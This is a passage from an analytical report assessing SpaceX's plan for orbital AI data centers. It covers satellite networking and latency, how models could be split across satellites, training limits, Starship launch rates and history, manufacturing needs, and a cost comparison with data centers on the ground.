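A user's question would travel over the internet to a Starlink ground station, or directly from the user's own Starlink dish to a satellite. Starlink satellites would pass it by laser to a Starmind satellite, which would run the model and send the answer back the same way. An FCC notice quotes SpaceX describing Starlink's laser network as "petabit", meaning at least a million gigabits per second in total. Starmind would depend on Starlink for nearly all its traffic. In its *Waiver Requests* to the FCC, SpaceX says the computing satellites would use their own radios only for limited backup communications.

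Each Starlink laser carries up to 200 gigabits per second, and the terminals on the V3 satellites should carry 400, according to *AsterMind V1* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper presenting a simulator for AI services in orbit. Each V3 satellite should be able to send one terabit per second to the ground, according to SpaceX's prospectus.

Each V3 satellite is designed to carry one terabit per second, which is plenty for text. If a Starmind satellite produced a million tokens per second at four bytes each, it would send 32 megabits per second. A million such satellites would send 32 terabits per second, the designed capacity of 32 V3 satellites. Packet headers could multiply that traffic by 50, which would take the capacity of 1,600 V3 satellites. SpaceX would need more than that because many satellites are over oceans at any moment. Video needs more capacity than text, and one high-definition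 stream of five megabits per second uses as much as about 150,000 tokens per second.

Musk put the delay at about three milliseconds, since light travels 300 kilometers per millisecond and the satellites would fly 600–800 kilometers up. But three milliseconds is the time for a one-way trip straight down. Starlink's median delay is about 25 milliseconds, according to ABI Research's *SpaceX’s IPO*, which cites SpaceX's filing.

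The dawn-dusk orbit adds to the delay, because a user at noon or midnight can be a quarter of the way around the planet from the nearest satellite. *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space* (Troch, Sanchez-Vital and colleagues, 2026) calculates a round trip of about 5 milliseconds for a user directly below the orbit and about 80 for one 10,000 kilometers away, using relay satellites in low orbit. These figures don't include time spent on queuing and processing.

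Guo and colleagues simulated a full day of chatbot traffic, 215,722 requests, on a network of 40 computing satellites in ten groups and 6,000 relay satellites. The median wait for the first token was 120–163 milliseconds, depending on how the network assigned requests. Sending each request to the nearest group produced the first token soonest, but sending it to the least busy group cut the median time for a complete answer from 5.4 seconds to 3.8, because the shorter queue saved more time than the extra distance added.

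### Splitting a model across satellites

Data centers often divide inference among several machines to use their chips more efficiently. Commonly, some machines read the prompt and others write the answer. The first group produces a large file of intermediate results, the KV cache, and sends it to the second group once per request. In an example from Troch and colleagues, a 32,000-token prompt produces a 12.6-gigabyte cache, which takes about a second to send at 100 gigabits per second and an eighth of a second at 800. Putting the two groups on satellites 1,000 kilometers apart adds only about three milliseconds, so the satellites can be far apart as long as the links between them are fast.

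Another arrangement splits each layer of the model between machines, which exchange a little data at every layer for every token. Long distances between satellites make this very slow. With a 94-layer model and satellites 100 kilometers apart, signals spend 63 milliseconds in transit per token, which limits each user to about 16 tokens per second. Troch and colleagues find that the satellites must be within one to three kilometers of each other to deliver 100 tokens per second with little time lost to communication.

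Guo and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large Chinese model, on four satellites with eight GPUs each. The model contains many sections called "experts", and only a few of them process any given token.

| How the satellites share the model | Time per token at 1 km | Time per token at 100 km |
|---|---|---|
| Each satellite runs a block of consecutive layers | not given | about 1 ms longer than at 1 km |
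| Pairs of satellites share each layer | 68 ms | 1,250 ms |
| All four satellites share the experts | 91 ms | 3,750 ms |

AI1 would avoid most of this by carrying 72 GPUs, more than twice as many as those four satellites together.

### Google's cluster of 81 satellites

Google intends its tight satellite clusters to work almost like one data center. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues aim for about ten terabits per second on each link, at least 50 times what a Starlink laser carries.

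The main obstacle is that little light reaches the receiver, because a laser beam spreads as it travels. A beam from a 10-centimeter telescope is at least 95 meters in radius after 5,000 kilometers, and a receiving telescope of the same size catches at most 1.6 microwatts of the five watts sent. At half the distance, the beam covers a quarter of the area, so the receiver catches four times as much light.

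Google would use transceivers like those on fiber-optic cables in data centers. Sending 24 colors of light through one telescope, at 400 gigabits per second each, gives 9.6 terabits per second but requires about 240 microwatts at the receiver. Satellites could get that much light at distances of up to about 300 kilometers. Flying much closer together would let them fit more beams into the same telescope area, using four smaller telescopes at 1.25 kilometers or 16 at 320 meters. Several beams would supply the tens of terabits per second that Beals says large AI jobs need.

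In a bench test with stationary equipment, Google used a single pair of transceivers to send 800 gigabits per second each way through open air, a twelfth of the target for one beam. In orbit, a telescope five kilometers from its partner would have to aim to within about five millimeters. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say commercial satellite lasers already point that accurately. The satellite Google launched in October flies alone, so it can't test links between satellites.

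Google's example cluster has 81 satellites within one kilometer of its center, with neighbors 100–200 meters apart. Each satellite follows its own orbit, and all the orbits take the same time, so thrusters don't have to hold the satellites in place. A satellite on a slightly stretched orbit slows down and falls behind near its highest point, then speeds up and pulls ahead near its lowest. Seen from the center of the cluster, it traces a small ellipse once per orbit.

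This motion needs no fuel in theory, but the Earth's equatorial bulge and possibly air resistance pull the cluster out of shape. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate that slightly changing the ellipses would reduce the drift from the bulge to less than three meters per second per year for each kilometer from the center. Small thrusters can correct that, but a dead satellite could collide with neighbors 100 meters away.

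Eighty-one satellites with AI1's average power would supply about 10 megawatts of compute, 1% of the amount at SpaceX's Memphis data centers. The number of satellites that fit in a flat cluster grows with the square of its radius, so 8,000 satellites at the same spacing would need a radius of about 10 kilometers.

### Training with 8,000 satellites

Van Berkel compares a ground data center of 8,000 racks and about a gigawatt with two hypothetical clusters of 8,000 satellites, one arranged as a flat sheet and the other as a cube. On the ground, layers of switches connect any rack to any other in a few steps. Each satellite has laser links only to its neighbors, four in the sheet and six in the cube, and each link runs at 100 gigabits per second, the speed of Starlink's lasers.

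| | Ground data center | Flat sheet of satellites | Cube of satellites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity between one half of the network and the other | 28,800 terabytes/s | 2.25 terabytes/s | 10 terabytes/s |
| Time for a signal to cross the network | 4 microseconds | 1,800 microseconds | 600 microseconds |

For a model with a trillion parameters, van Berkel assumes that the racks process a million tokens between all-reduces, which takes about three milliseconds at the assumed speeds. The averaging then moves 12 terabytes between the two halves of the network, which takes 1.2 seconds in the cube and more than five in the sheet. The GPUs would be idle more than 99% of the time. Van Berkel therefore expects training in orbit to cost at least 100 times as much, but calls this model of training "crude" and the figure a rough indication.

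Two of the assumptions make orbit look worse than it has to. With Google's planned ten-terabit links, the averaging in the cube would take 12 milliseconds instead of 1.2 seconds. Developers also use larger batches than assumed here. Meta processed up to 16 million tokens per step for Llama 3, which would give the GPUs 16 times as much work between averages. With both changes, the calculation would take longer than the averaging, so the network would no longer be the main limit.

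But models with many experts need less calculation per token and still require averaging all their parameters, which could cancel much of the gain. The usual all-reduce methods also send the data across such a network more than once. Van Berkel adds that larger satellites wouldn't help, because with eight times the compute in each, the cube would shrink to 1,000 satellites and have only a quarter as many links across its middle.

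The factor of 100 therefore mostly describes Starlink's current lasers. It still applies fairly well to AI1, because splitting its one terabit per second among six neighbors would give each less than 170 gigabits per second. Google's design could do far better, but only if tens of thousands of its links work at once on moving satellites.

Averaging less often is one possible alternative to all-reduce, though Van Berkel sees no obvious one. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind trained language models on eight separate groups of chips with 500 times less communication and no loss of quality. Their largest model had only 400 million parameters, so this is weak evidence about models thousands of times larger. Van Berkel doesn't find it credible that training the largest models in orbit will be cost-effective within three years, and considers even ten years optimistic.

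### Which jobs could move first

Thummala and Falco (2025), in *When to compute in space*, propose a rule for choosing where to run a job. It begins with hard limits on delay, reliability, quality, cost and legality, and excludes any location that breaks one of them. The remaining locations get a score from 0 to 1 on each measure, such as energy use or availability of the link. The rule combines these into a weighted average and subtracts a penalty for missing data:

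Final score = weighted average − λ × (share of the total weight with no data)

The user sets λ, between 0 and 1, according to how much risk missing data poses. The location with the highest final score wins.

The paper applies the rule to software that detects intrusions into a spacecraft's computer. Both ground options exceeded the 250-millisecond limit, and an orbital data center scored 0.745 against 0.742 for the spacecraft's own computer. The difference comes from a smaller penalty for missing data, although the paper lists the same measures for both. In a training example modeled on Project Suncatcher, a ground data center with TPUs scored 0.784 against 0.675 for the orbital cluster, even though orbit was cheaper per unit of training. All the numbers were hypothetical, so the scores are weak evidence about real systems. Checking the hard limits first is still sensible, because a low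 price can't make up for results that arrive too late or a job that breaks the law.

Some jobs fail that check. A robot that must react within 20 milliseconds can't wait 80 milliseconds for an answer, and some laws require data to stay in a particular country. AI agents are a mixed case. Troch and colleagues point out that each call an agent makes to a program on Earth may need another round trip to the ground. An agent that makes 200 such calls in a row could lose 16 seconds, which hardly matters in an hour-long job but would be annoying in a one-minute task.

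Large datasets are another reason to stay on the ground. NASA holds the record for laser communication between low orbit and the ground, at 200 gigabits per second. At that speed, 100 petabytes of video would take 46 days to transfer, even if clouds never interrupted the link.

The easiest jobs to move to orbit are those whose data already comes from space, such as sorting satellite images before sending down the useful ones, but that market is small. Inference that fits on one satellite, such as running chatbots or processing batches of documents, is a much larger opportunity. Van Berkel finds it promising because slow links between satellites don't affect a satellite that works alone. Part of training could move too, because in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own graded attempts at a task, and producing those attempts is inference.

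That could be a large share of AI computing, but Musk's prediction leaves at most one part in 200 on the ground. AI companies use far more than that to train their largest models. Taken literally, "all compute" also includes the processors in phones and cars. The processors in five billion phones would draw a gigawatt if they averaged only a fifth of a watt each, which is more than the 0.6 gigawatts that could stay on Earth once Starmind was complete. Musk probably meant data centers, but even then training would have to move to orbit too, on clusters about 100 times larger than the one Google has described.

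## Building and launching the satellites

Musk calls the calculation behind his plan "the basic math". As van Berkel quotes it, SpaceX would launch a million tonnes of satellites a year, each supplying 100 kilowatts of compute per tonne, which would add 100 gigawatts a year. Musk also sees a path to a terawatt a year with launches from Earth alone.

The multiplication is correct, but AI1 falls short of 100 kilowatts per tonne, and heavier satellites take more rockets.

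### The weight of a satellite

AI1 satellites average 120 kilowatts each, so supplying 100 gigawatts would take about 830,000 of them. SpaceX would have to launch most of its million-satellite constellation in a single year. To match Musk's figure of 100 kilowatts per tonne, each satellite could weigh no more than 1.2 tonnes.

SpaceX's own target is less ambitious, at 70 kilowatts per ton for AI1. If that figure refers to AI1's peak power of 150 kilowatts, the satellite would weigh about 2.1 tonnes and supply an average of 56 kilowatts per tonne. Launching a million tonnes a year would then add 56 gigawatts a year, and adding 100 gigawatts would take about 1.8 million tonnes.

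Even 2.1 tonnes will be hard to achieve, because the solar wings and radiator alone could weigh that much. If each AI1 satellite weighed three tonnes, 100 gigawatts of satellites would weigh 2.5 million tonnes.

The blog post *Is Starmind Realistic?* (Kennedy, 2026) repeats a claim that one Starship will carry 30 to 50 AI1 satellites. With a payload of 100 tonnes, each would weigh 2.0–3.3 tonnes, which puts SpaceX's target near the light end of that range. This is weak evidence, because Kennedy took the number from another website and the post elsewhere gives about 12,000 launches for a million satellites, or more than 80 per flight.

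### How many flights

Van Berkel assumes that a Starship carries 200 tonnes. Launching a million tonnes a year takes 5,000 flights at that payload, or 10,000 if each Starship carries 100 tonnes. This table shows how the number of flights changes with the weight of the satellites and how many fit on board.

| To add 100 GW a year with AI1 | Satellites per flight | Flights a year | Flights a day |
|---|---|---|---|
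| 1.2 t each (Musk's 100 kW per tonne), 200 t payload | 167 | 5,000 | 14 |
| 1.2 t each, 100 t payload | 83 | 10,000 | 27 |
| 2.1 t each (SpaceX's target), 200 t payload | 93 | 8,900 | 24 |
| 2.1 t each, 100 t payload | 47 | 17,900 | 49 |
| Low end of the range Kennedy gives | 30 | 27,800 | 76 |
| Same number as the Starlink V3 satellites on each orbital flight so far | 26 | 32,100 | 88 |

The last row may be too pessimistic. Starship has carried 26 Starlink V3 satellites on each of its two orbital flights, which is about 52 tonnes per flight at van Berkel's estimate of two tonnes per satellite. SpaceX may have loaded these test flights lightly. But a cargo bay can fill up before the rocket reaches its weight limit, and AI1 has at least twice V3's area of solar panels to fold away, plus the radiator.

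Musk is aiming for 10,000 Starship launches a year by 2030, more than one an hour, according to *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?* (Wall, 2026). At 100 tonnes per flight, that is a million tonnes a year. Using all of that capacity for data centers would leave no flights for the 100,000 Starlink V3 satellites that SpaceX also wants to launch, or for NASA's moon landings.

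The dawn-dusk orbit makes a high launch rate harder to reach. A rocket can enter a given orbit efficiently only when the launch site passes beneath that orbit, which for a dawn-dusk orbit happens around dawn and dusk. At other hours, SpaceX could launch only to the other orbits in its application. A near-polar launch also lacks the roughly 0.4 kilometers per second that the Earth's rotation adds to an eastward launch from Texas, so Starship will carry less to these orbits than to an ordinary low orbit.

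### Starship's record in 2026

SpaceX launched Starship four times between January and early December 2026. The first, on May 22, introduced the third version of the rocket. One of the booster's 33 engines shut down early during the climb, and others failed to run properly when the booster tried to fly back, according to Spaceflight Now's *Musk praises “epic” Super Heavy-Starship launch* (2026). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American launches, then required an investigation before Starship could fly again, according to Spaceflight Now's *FAA requires SpaceX-led mishap investigation before resumption of Starship launches* (2026). The next flight, on July 24, went well, according to Aviation Week's *SpaceX Nails Test Objectives For Starship-Super Heavy Flight 13* (2026). SpaceX deliberately kept the May and July flights just short of orbit.

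Starship reached orbit for the first time on September 28. One of the upper stage's six engines shut down early during the ascent, and the other five burned longer to compensate, according to a SpaceX summary reproduced in *SpaceX Report* (David, 2026). *Starship (finally) reaches orbit* (Foust, 2026) recounts that the company's commentator first told viewers the ship would not go into orbit, then announced about ten minutes later that it would, because the rest of the mission didn't need the failed engine.

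A single engine then fired for 19 seconds and put Starship into a roughly circular orbit about 275 kilometers up. It released 26 Starlink V3 satellites over half an hour, and SpaceX soon made contact with all of them. The satellites use their own thrusters to climb to their final orbits, and AI1 would presumably do the same to reach 600–800 kilometers. SpaceX brought the ship down in the Pacific after less than two orbits instead of the planned six or so. The booster also had engine trouble. Only 31 of its 33 engines relit for the return, and only 11 of 13 relit for landing.

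The November 13 flight delivered another 26 satellites. After 14 orbits and 22.5 hours, the upper stage returned to Texas, where two mechanical arms on the launch tower caught it in midair, according to Cosmic Log's *SpaceX catches a Starship from orbit for the first time* (2026). SpaceX had never before tried to catch an upper stage, which comes back much faster than a booster.

SpaceX also meant to catch the booster minutes after launch, but the booster diverted to the Gulf of Mexico. Wall and Cosmic Log attribute this to a fuel alarm, while *SpaceX Catches a Starship* (Smith, 2026) reports that the guidance system found the booster out of position. SpaceX was still investigating the cause.

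The next Starship will launch on December 16 at the earliest, carrying 26 more Starlink V3 satellites, according to *SpaceX年底發射排程滿檔 星艦第16次試飛預計12月中旬登場* (林, 2026). SpaceX test-fired the rocket's engines on December 5. If it flies on time, the gap between flights will have shrunk from nine weeks in the summer to less than five.

SpaceX's older rocket, Falcon 9, flies far more often. By May 30 it had flown 50 Starlink missions in 2026, one every three days, according to Spaceflight Now. Van Berkel reports that SpaceX launched 12 to 16 Falcons a month in 2025. Even if it had launched 16 every month, each carrying 29 Starlink satellites of 0.8 tonnes, it would have put about 4,450 tonnes into orbit that year. Musk's million tonnes is about 225 times as much.

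### Reusing what comes back

SpaceX has caught three boosters, all from earlier versions of the rocket. It has reflown two of them, one about four months after its previous flight and the other after about seven. It has never reflown an upper stage.

The number of rockets SpaceX needs depends on how soon each one can fly again. At 27 flights a day, it would need more than 3,000 boosters if each took four months to fly again, but only 27 if each took a day. Upper stages need longer between flights because, after reaching a near-polar orbit, they must wait about half a day for the launch site to pass under their path again.

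The upper stage is also harder to reuse because it returns through the atmosphere at orbital speed. SpaceX is analyzing how the heat shield of the ship it caught in November withstood the descent. NASA's experience with the Space Shuttle is a reason for caution, because workers had to inspect and repair thousands of heat-shield tiles between flights. The five shuttles returned from orbit 133 times in 30 years, Smith notes, or only four or five flights a year for the whole fleet. Starship is a newer design, built to fly again quickly, but SpaceX has not yet shown that it can.

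In September Musk said SpaceX would refly both stages "at the end of this year or, more likely, early next year", and set a goal of full and rapid reuse in 2027. The December flight uses two new vehicles (Lausson, 2026, *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship devait marquer un tournant*), so early 2027 is now the realistic date for the first reflight of the upper stage.

SpaceX doesn't need to reuse upper stages to put its first computing satellites in orbit. It could discard them, as it did in September, and build a new one for each flight. Launching one gigawatt of satellites a year would take about 180 flights carrying 47 satellites each, so SpaceX would have to build an upper stage every two days. At a hundred gigawatts a year, it would have to build 49 a day.

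### Factories, chips and solar cells

SpaceX intends to build the satellites at Gigasat, a new factory in Bastrop, Texas, as Griessel (2026) reports in *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner*. According to Kennedy, it aims for volume production there by late 2027. The launch rates that Musk named in June give an idea of the output it would need:

| Launch rate | Musk's date in June | AI1 satellites a day | GPUs a year | Flights, at 47 satellites each |
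|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW a year | end of 2027 | 23 | 0.6 million | one every two days |
| 10 GW a year | about a year later | 230 | 6 million | 5 a day |
| 100 GW a year | perhaps a year after that | 2,300 | 60 million | 49 a day |

SpaceX flew 50 Starlink missions in the first five months of 2026. If each carried 24 to 29 satellites, as was typical that spring, SpaceX launched eight to ten satellites a day. The rate in the first row is more than double that, with satellites more than two and a half times as heavy. It looks achievable for a company that already mass-produces satellites, though perhaps not by the end of 2027. The rate in the last row is one satellite every 38 seconds, around the clock.

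The GPUs are a harder problem, since the last row would require about twice what TSMC makes today. Musk plans to supply them by building a chip factory called Terafab. But a new factory for advanced chips usually takes years to build and bring to full output, so Terafab is unlikely to supply much for launches in 2027 or 2028.

Terafab's role in Starmind is also unclear, because SpaceX has committed to Nvidia, whose chips are made by TSMC. James (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft* that AI1's chip payload is interchangeable. Later satellites could therefore carry Terafab chips if the agreement with Nvidia allows it.

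There may not be customers for that much compute by then, either. Van Berkel compares Musk's figure with a forecast of worldwide data center investment and finds that its 2030 capacity for either training or inference is well below 100 gigawatts a year.

Solar cells look like less of an obstacle. An AI1 satellite needs 600–765 square meters of panels when new, so 830,000 satellites would need 500–640 square kilometers a year. With 20% efficient cells, that is about 100–130 gigawatts by the rating manufacturers use for solar cells on the ground. SpaceX and Tesla could make enough cells if both reached Musk's targets, but neither is close yet.

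### Replacing a fifth of the satellites every year

SpaceX would have to keep replacing its orbital data centers, although Musk's "basic math" has them running with "no ongoing operational or maintenance needs". Starlink satellites are designed to last about five years, and an AI chip is out of date by then. With five-year lives, maintaining a constellation of a million satellites would require 200,000 replacements a year, or about 550 a day.

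At SpaceX's target weight, those replacements would total about 430,000 tonnes. Launching them would take 2,100 to 4,300 flights a year, or 6 to 12 a day, for as long as Starmind operated. Replacing satellites that failed early would take more flights.

Musk's planned launch rate and constellation size also conflict once replacement is taken into account. If SpaceX launches 830,000 satellites a year and each lasts five years, the constellation grows to more than four million. Keeping it at one million AI1 satellites would limit launches to 24 gigawatts of new compute a year, or 35 with the more powerful Nvidia version.

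To keep launching 100 gigawatts a year within the limit of a million satellites, SpaceX would need satellites that average 500 kilowatts, about four times as much as AI1. Musk may expect later designs to reach that level. If satellites stayed at AI1's power, SpaceX could launch 100 gigawatts a year for little more than a year before it reached the limit.

### The dates, and how earlier ones turned out

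SpaceX's securities filing gave 2028 as the earliest year for the first satellites. In August Musk moved the date up, writing on X that the Nvidia system would launch "in Q4 next year, with significant scale in 2028" (OODA Loop, *SpaceX orbital data center launch moved up to 2027, Musk says*). At a conference in September, SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, also spoke of a first launch in 2027, Griessel reports.

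Neither statement defines "significant scale". A first launch in the last quarter of 2027 is also hard to reconcile with the June target of one gigawatt a year by the end of that quarter. SpaceX would have to go from its first satellite to 23 a day, or 16 a day of the Nvidia version, within three months.

Musk's dates for Starship have often slipped, recently by months and earlier by years. In September 2019 he said he wanted Starship to try for orbit within six months, and it reached orbit seven years later. At the start of August 2026, he said SpaceX would try to catch the upper stage on the next flight, tentatively planned for the end of that month. Later in August he postponed the catch attempt to "in a few months", Foust reports, and the next flight slipped to late September. SpaceX caught the stage on its first attempt, in mid-November, two and a half months after the original date.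 Musk had put the odds of success at 50–60%.

Two other plans for 2026 are running late. The December flight was supposed to be the first Starship launch from Florida, but it may now leave from Texas, and the Florida site may have to wait until February, according to Lausson. KSL's *SpaceX's Starship reaches orbit for the first time, deploys Starlink satellites* (2026) reported in September that SpaceX also planned to put Starship into routine use before the end of the year, but a single test flight in December would not meet that goal.

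This record supports the date for the first launch more than the date for significant scale. Launching a single satellite takes one working Starship and one finished AI1, and a delay like the one before November's catch would push the launch only into early 2028, the year in SpaceX's filing. Reaching significant scale also takes rapid reuse, a new factory and a large supply of GPUs, all at about the same time. If it were delayed as long as Starship's first orbit was, it would come in the mid-2030s.

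## The cost of computing in orbit compared with the ground

In the first weeks of 2026, Musk said several times that orbit would be the cheapest place for AI within two to three years, or between early 2028 and early 2029. The Next Web's *SpaceX’s IPO filing says its orbital data centres may never work* reports that in January, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he called AI in space a "no-brainer" achievable within that time.

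| Occasion | Musk's estimate | Falls due |
|---|---|---|
| Davos, January 2026 | 2–3 years | January 2028 to January 2029 |
| Announcement of the merger with xAI, February 2, 2026 | 2–3 years | February 2028 to February 2029 |
| Interview with Collison and Patel, February 2026 | 30–36 months | August 2028 to February 2029 |

In the merger announcement, Musk wrote that "the lowest-cost way to generate AI compute will be in space". The merger took effect on February 2, 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the draft prospectus for its stock market listing. Van Berkel cites this announcement on SpaceX's site but dates the sentence to October 2025, which would make the prediction due as early as October 2027.

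SpaceX plans to launch its first computing satellite in the last quarter of 2027. That leaves between a few months and a little over a year to show that computing in orbit is cheaper. In the prospectus, SpaceX gives no date for this and says only that it can "eventually achieve a lower cost than terrestrial data centers over time".

### A kilowatt on the ground

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put the cost of an AI data center at about $50 billion per gigawatt, or $50,000 per kilowatt. Nishball and colleagues put the cost of the building and power equipment at $12,000–15,000 per kilowatt for a site with a grid connection. The higher figure leaves $35,000 per kilowatt for the chips and the equipment around them.

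Van Berkel gives a similar total, $35–60 billion per gigawatt, but attributes only $12–20 billion of it to computing hardware. This looks too low, because the title of a study van Berkel cites, by the research group Epoch AI, puts servers at 60% of the total cost of owning such a data center. Van Berkel's figures for running costs are more useful. The table puts electricity at about $600 a year per kilowatt, and staff, maintenance and property taxes add roughly $300.

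To compare these costs with a satellite's, the purchase price has to become a yearly payment that covers both the price and the interest. The standard formula, which Turyshev also uses, is:

yearly payment = price × r(1 + r)ⁿ / ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1)

Here r is the interest rate and n is the number of years the equipment lasts. At 10% interest, each $1,000 spent on chips that last five years costs $264 a year, compared with $131 a year for a building that lasts 15 years. A satellite's body has to pay for itself in about five years, like the chips it carries, so each dollar spent on it costs about twice as much per year as a dollar spent on a building.

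### The same kilowatt in orbit

At SpaceX's target weight of about 2.1 tonnes, AI1 would weigh 18 kilograms per kilowatt of average power. Turyshev uses the public price of a Falcon 9 launch, about $3,400 per kilogram, as a benchmark. According to its prospectus, SpaceX aims for Starship to cut the cost of reaching orbit by at least 99% from a historical average of $18,500 per kilogram. That would bring it to $185 or less, close to the $200 that Google and van Berkel assume.

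SpaceX also has a more ambitious target of using each part of the rocket 100 times. Google's researchers calculate that a launch would then cost SpaceX about $15 per kilogram.

SpaceX doesn't publish what its satellites cost to build. The example below assumes a build cost of $1,000 per kilogram, which is very cheap for a spacecraft and plausible only with mass production. It also assumes that the satellite costs nothing to operate, which makes computing in orbit look less expensive than it would be.

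Failures raise the cost because the owner keeps paying for equipment that no longer works. If a fraction λ of the capacity fails each year over a life of T years, Turyshev multiplies the cost by:

λT / (1 − e^(−λT))

With losses of 10% a year, close to the 9% that Forethought assumes for chips, the factor over five years is 1.27.

| Cost per kilowatt per year | Ground | Orbit, launch at $3,400/kg | Orbit, $200/kg | Orbit, $185/kg | Orbit, $15/kg |
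|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | $9,230 | $9,230 | $9,230 | $9,230 | $9,230 |
| Building and power equipment | $1,970 | – | – | – | – |
| Satellite body | – | $4,750 | $4,750 | $4,750 | $4,750 |
| Launch | – | $16,140 | $950 | $880 | $70 |
| Electricity | $600 | – | – | – | – |
| Staff, maintenance, taxes | $300 | – | – | – | – |
| Total | $12,100 | $30,120 | $14,930 | $14,860 | $14,050 |
| Total with 10% annual losses in orbit | – | $38,300 | $19,000 | $18,900 | $17,900 |

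At SpaceX's current public launch price, computing in orbit costs about three times as much as on the ground. That price includes a profit that SpaceX doesn't have to charge itself. If its margin is 75%, as the highest estimates suggest, its own launch cost is about $850 per kilogram, and computing in orbit would cost 1.9 times as much as on the ground.

At a launch cost of $200 per kilogram, computing in orbit still costs 57% more than on the ground. Cutting the launch cost to $15 hardly reduces the total, because launch is already a small part of it.

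### What matters once launch is cheap

The next table starts from the $200 case and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Cost per kilowatt per year | Compared with the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $19,000 | 57% more |
| Launch at $15/kg | $17,900 | 48% more |
| Satellite body at $500/kg | $16,000 | 32% more |
| Weight of 10 kg per kilowatt, as in Musk's "basic math" | $15,800 | 30% more |
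| Losses of 2% a year | $15,700 | 30% more |
| Interest at 15%, for a riskier investment | $21,500 | 77% more |
| Weight of 40 kg per kilowatt, as Turyshev assumes | $27,800 | 130% more |
| $500/kg body, 10 kg per kilowatt and 2% losses together | $11,600 | 4% less |

The failure rate matters most because it affects the chips, by far the largest expense. If 10% are lost each year, the chips alone cost $11,700 per kilowatt per year, almost as much as the whole data center on the ground. Even with free satellites and launches, computing in orbit would then be only about 3% cheaper than on the ground. Testing the racks before launch is therefore more important to Musk's cost claim than the last reductions in launch cost.

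Weight has the largest effect in the other direction. An overweight satellite costs more to build and launch, and building is the larger cost once launch is cheap.

Computing in orbit can be cheaper than on the ground, as the last row shows, but only by a small margin and only if everything goes right. Any orbital design could save at most the 24% of the ground cost that isn't spent on chips. Orbit can't be what Musk described to Patel as "by far the cheapest place" unless costs on the ground rise.

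The cost of computing on the ground could rise. Turyshev allows up to $40,000 per kilowatt for the building, power and cooling of an expensive site. At that figure, computing on the ground would cost $15,400 a year, about the same as in orbit with losses of 2%. Musk's cost claim therefore depends partly on his claim about electricity.

The comparison also depends on how quickly chips go out of date. Turyshev considers a case where the performance per watt of new chips improves by 20% a year, so an old chip's output steadily loses value. Combined with losses of 10%, this raises the penalty factor from 1.27 to 1.93. But chips in data centers on the ground age too, so most of that increase applies there as well. The disadvantage specific to orbit is that the operator can't install new chips in an old satellite, and a finished rack may wait months for a launch.

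Transmitting text should cost little. If SpaceX charged itself one cent per gigabyte, communication would cost about $10 per kilowatt per year for a satellite that produced a million tokens per second.

Financing may be harder than the interest rate suggests because the sums are so large. In the $200 case, a gigawatt in orbit costs about $57 billion to build and launch, including $35 billion for chips. Musk's 100 gigawatts a year would cost $5.7 trillion annually. According to its prospectus, SpaceX had revenue of $18.7 billion and an operating loss of $2.6 billion in 2025.

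### Google's case for $200 per kilogram

Beals wrote in November 2025 that launch prices may fall below $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s. He said that at that price, launching and operating a data center in space could cost roughly as much per kilowatt as the electricity for one on the ground.

The forecast extends a past trend. Google's researchers found that SpaceX's price per kilogram fell by about 20% each time the total mass it had launched doubled. They started from the introduction of Falcon Heavy, SpaceX's larger partly reusable rocket, when the price was about $1,800 per kilogram and SpaceX had launched about 400 tonnes. At that rate, the price would reach $200 after almost ten more doublings, when the total launched would be some 370,000 tonnes. To launch that much in ten years, Starship would have to fly about 180 times a year, carrying 200 tonnes each time.

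That is far below Musk's target of 10,000 flights a year but far above anything SpaceX has done. By the end of March 2026, the company had launched about 7,400 tonnes in total, according to the prospectus.

Prices since Falcon Heavy haven't fit the trend well. The increase from 400 tonnes to 7,400 is a little over four doublings, which should have cut the price to about $700 per kilogram. But Falcon 9's public price is about $3,400 per kilogram, up from roughly $2,700 for the first version in 2010. SpaceX has had little competition, so its own costs have probably fallen much more than its prices. The trend is therefore a poor guide to what Google will pay for a launch, though it may still be a fair guide to SpaceX's costs.

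The researchers also estimated Starship's cost from its planned size, engines and reuse. The cost is about $460 per kilogram if SpaceX discards the whole rocket after one flight, at most $60 if it uses each part ten times and $15 if it uses each part 100 times. Because of fuel, it cannot fall below about $8. The estimate assumes, based on Falcon 9, that repairs between flights cost about 1% of the rocket's price. If repairs cost 15%, the cost with 100 uses rises to $38. SpaceX has not yet reflown an upper stage, so nobody knows what repairs to its heat shield will cost.

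Google's comparison with electricity counts only the cost of launching a satellite, not of building it. A Starlink V2 satellite weighs 575 kilograms and generates about 28 kilowatts. At $200 per kilogram, launching one would cost about $810 per kilowatt per year over a five-year life. Electricity for American data centers costs between $570 and $3,000 a year for the same amount of power. But a Starlink satellite doesn't carry a rack of AI chips or the radiator needed to cool one. So even if Google is right about launch prices, its calculation doesn't show that computing in orbit would be as cheap as on the ground. Its researchers wrote that they had not done a full economic analysis.

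### Turyshev's limit and van Berkel's estimate

Turyshev asks how much a satellite may cost before orbit loses to the ground. He leaves the chips out, because both sides need them, and requires that:

(launch + construction cost per kg) × (kg per kilowatt) + communications + operations ≤ cost of ground infrastructure per kilowatt

He adds 5–30 kilograms of structure, thrusters, shielding and other equipment to the 29.4 kilograms per kilowatt of solar panels, batteries and radiator, for a total of 34–59 kilograms. He uses 40 for his main example. Ground infrastructure costs $10,000–40,000 per kilowatt in his model, so launch and construction together can cost at most $250–1,000 per kilogram to match it. A Falcon 9 launch alone costs 3.4 to 13.5 times that limit. Every $1,000 per kilowatt spent on communications or operations lowers the limit by $25 per kilogram.

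The result depends heavily on weight per kilowatt. At AI1's target of 18 kilograms per kilowatt, the same formula allows about $560–2,200 per kilogram, which looks achievable with cheap launches and mass production. If AI1 is twice as heavy as planned, most of that margin disappears.

Turyshev is more hopeful about satellites that do some computing alongside another job. On a communications satellite, revenue from the network already pays for the satellite's body, links and control center, so income from computing has to cover only the extra cost. Starmind would get part of this benefit by using Starlink to carry its traffic, but its satellites would have no other job, so income from computing would have to cover the full cost of their solar panels and radiators.

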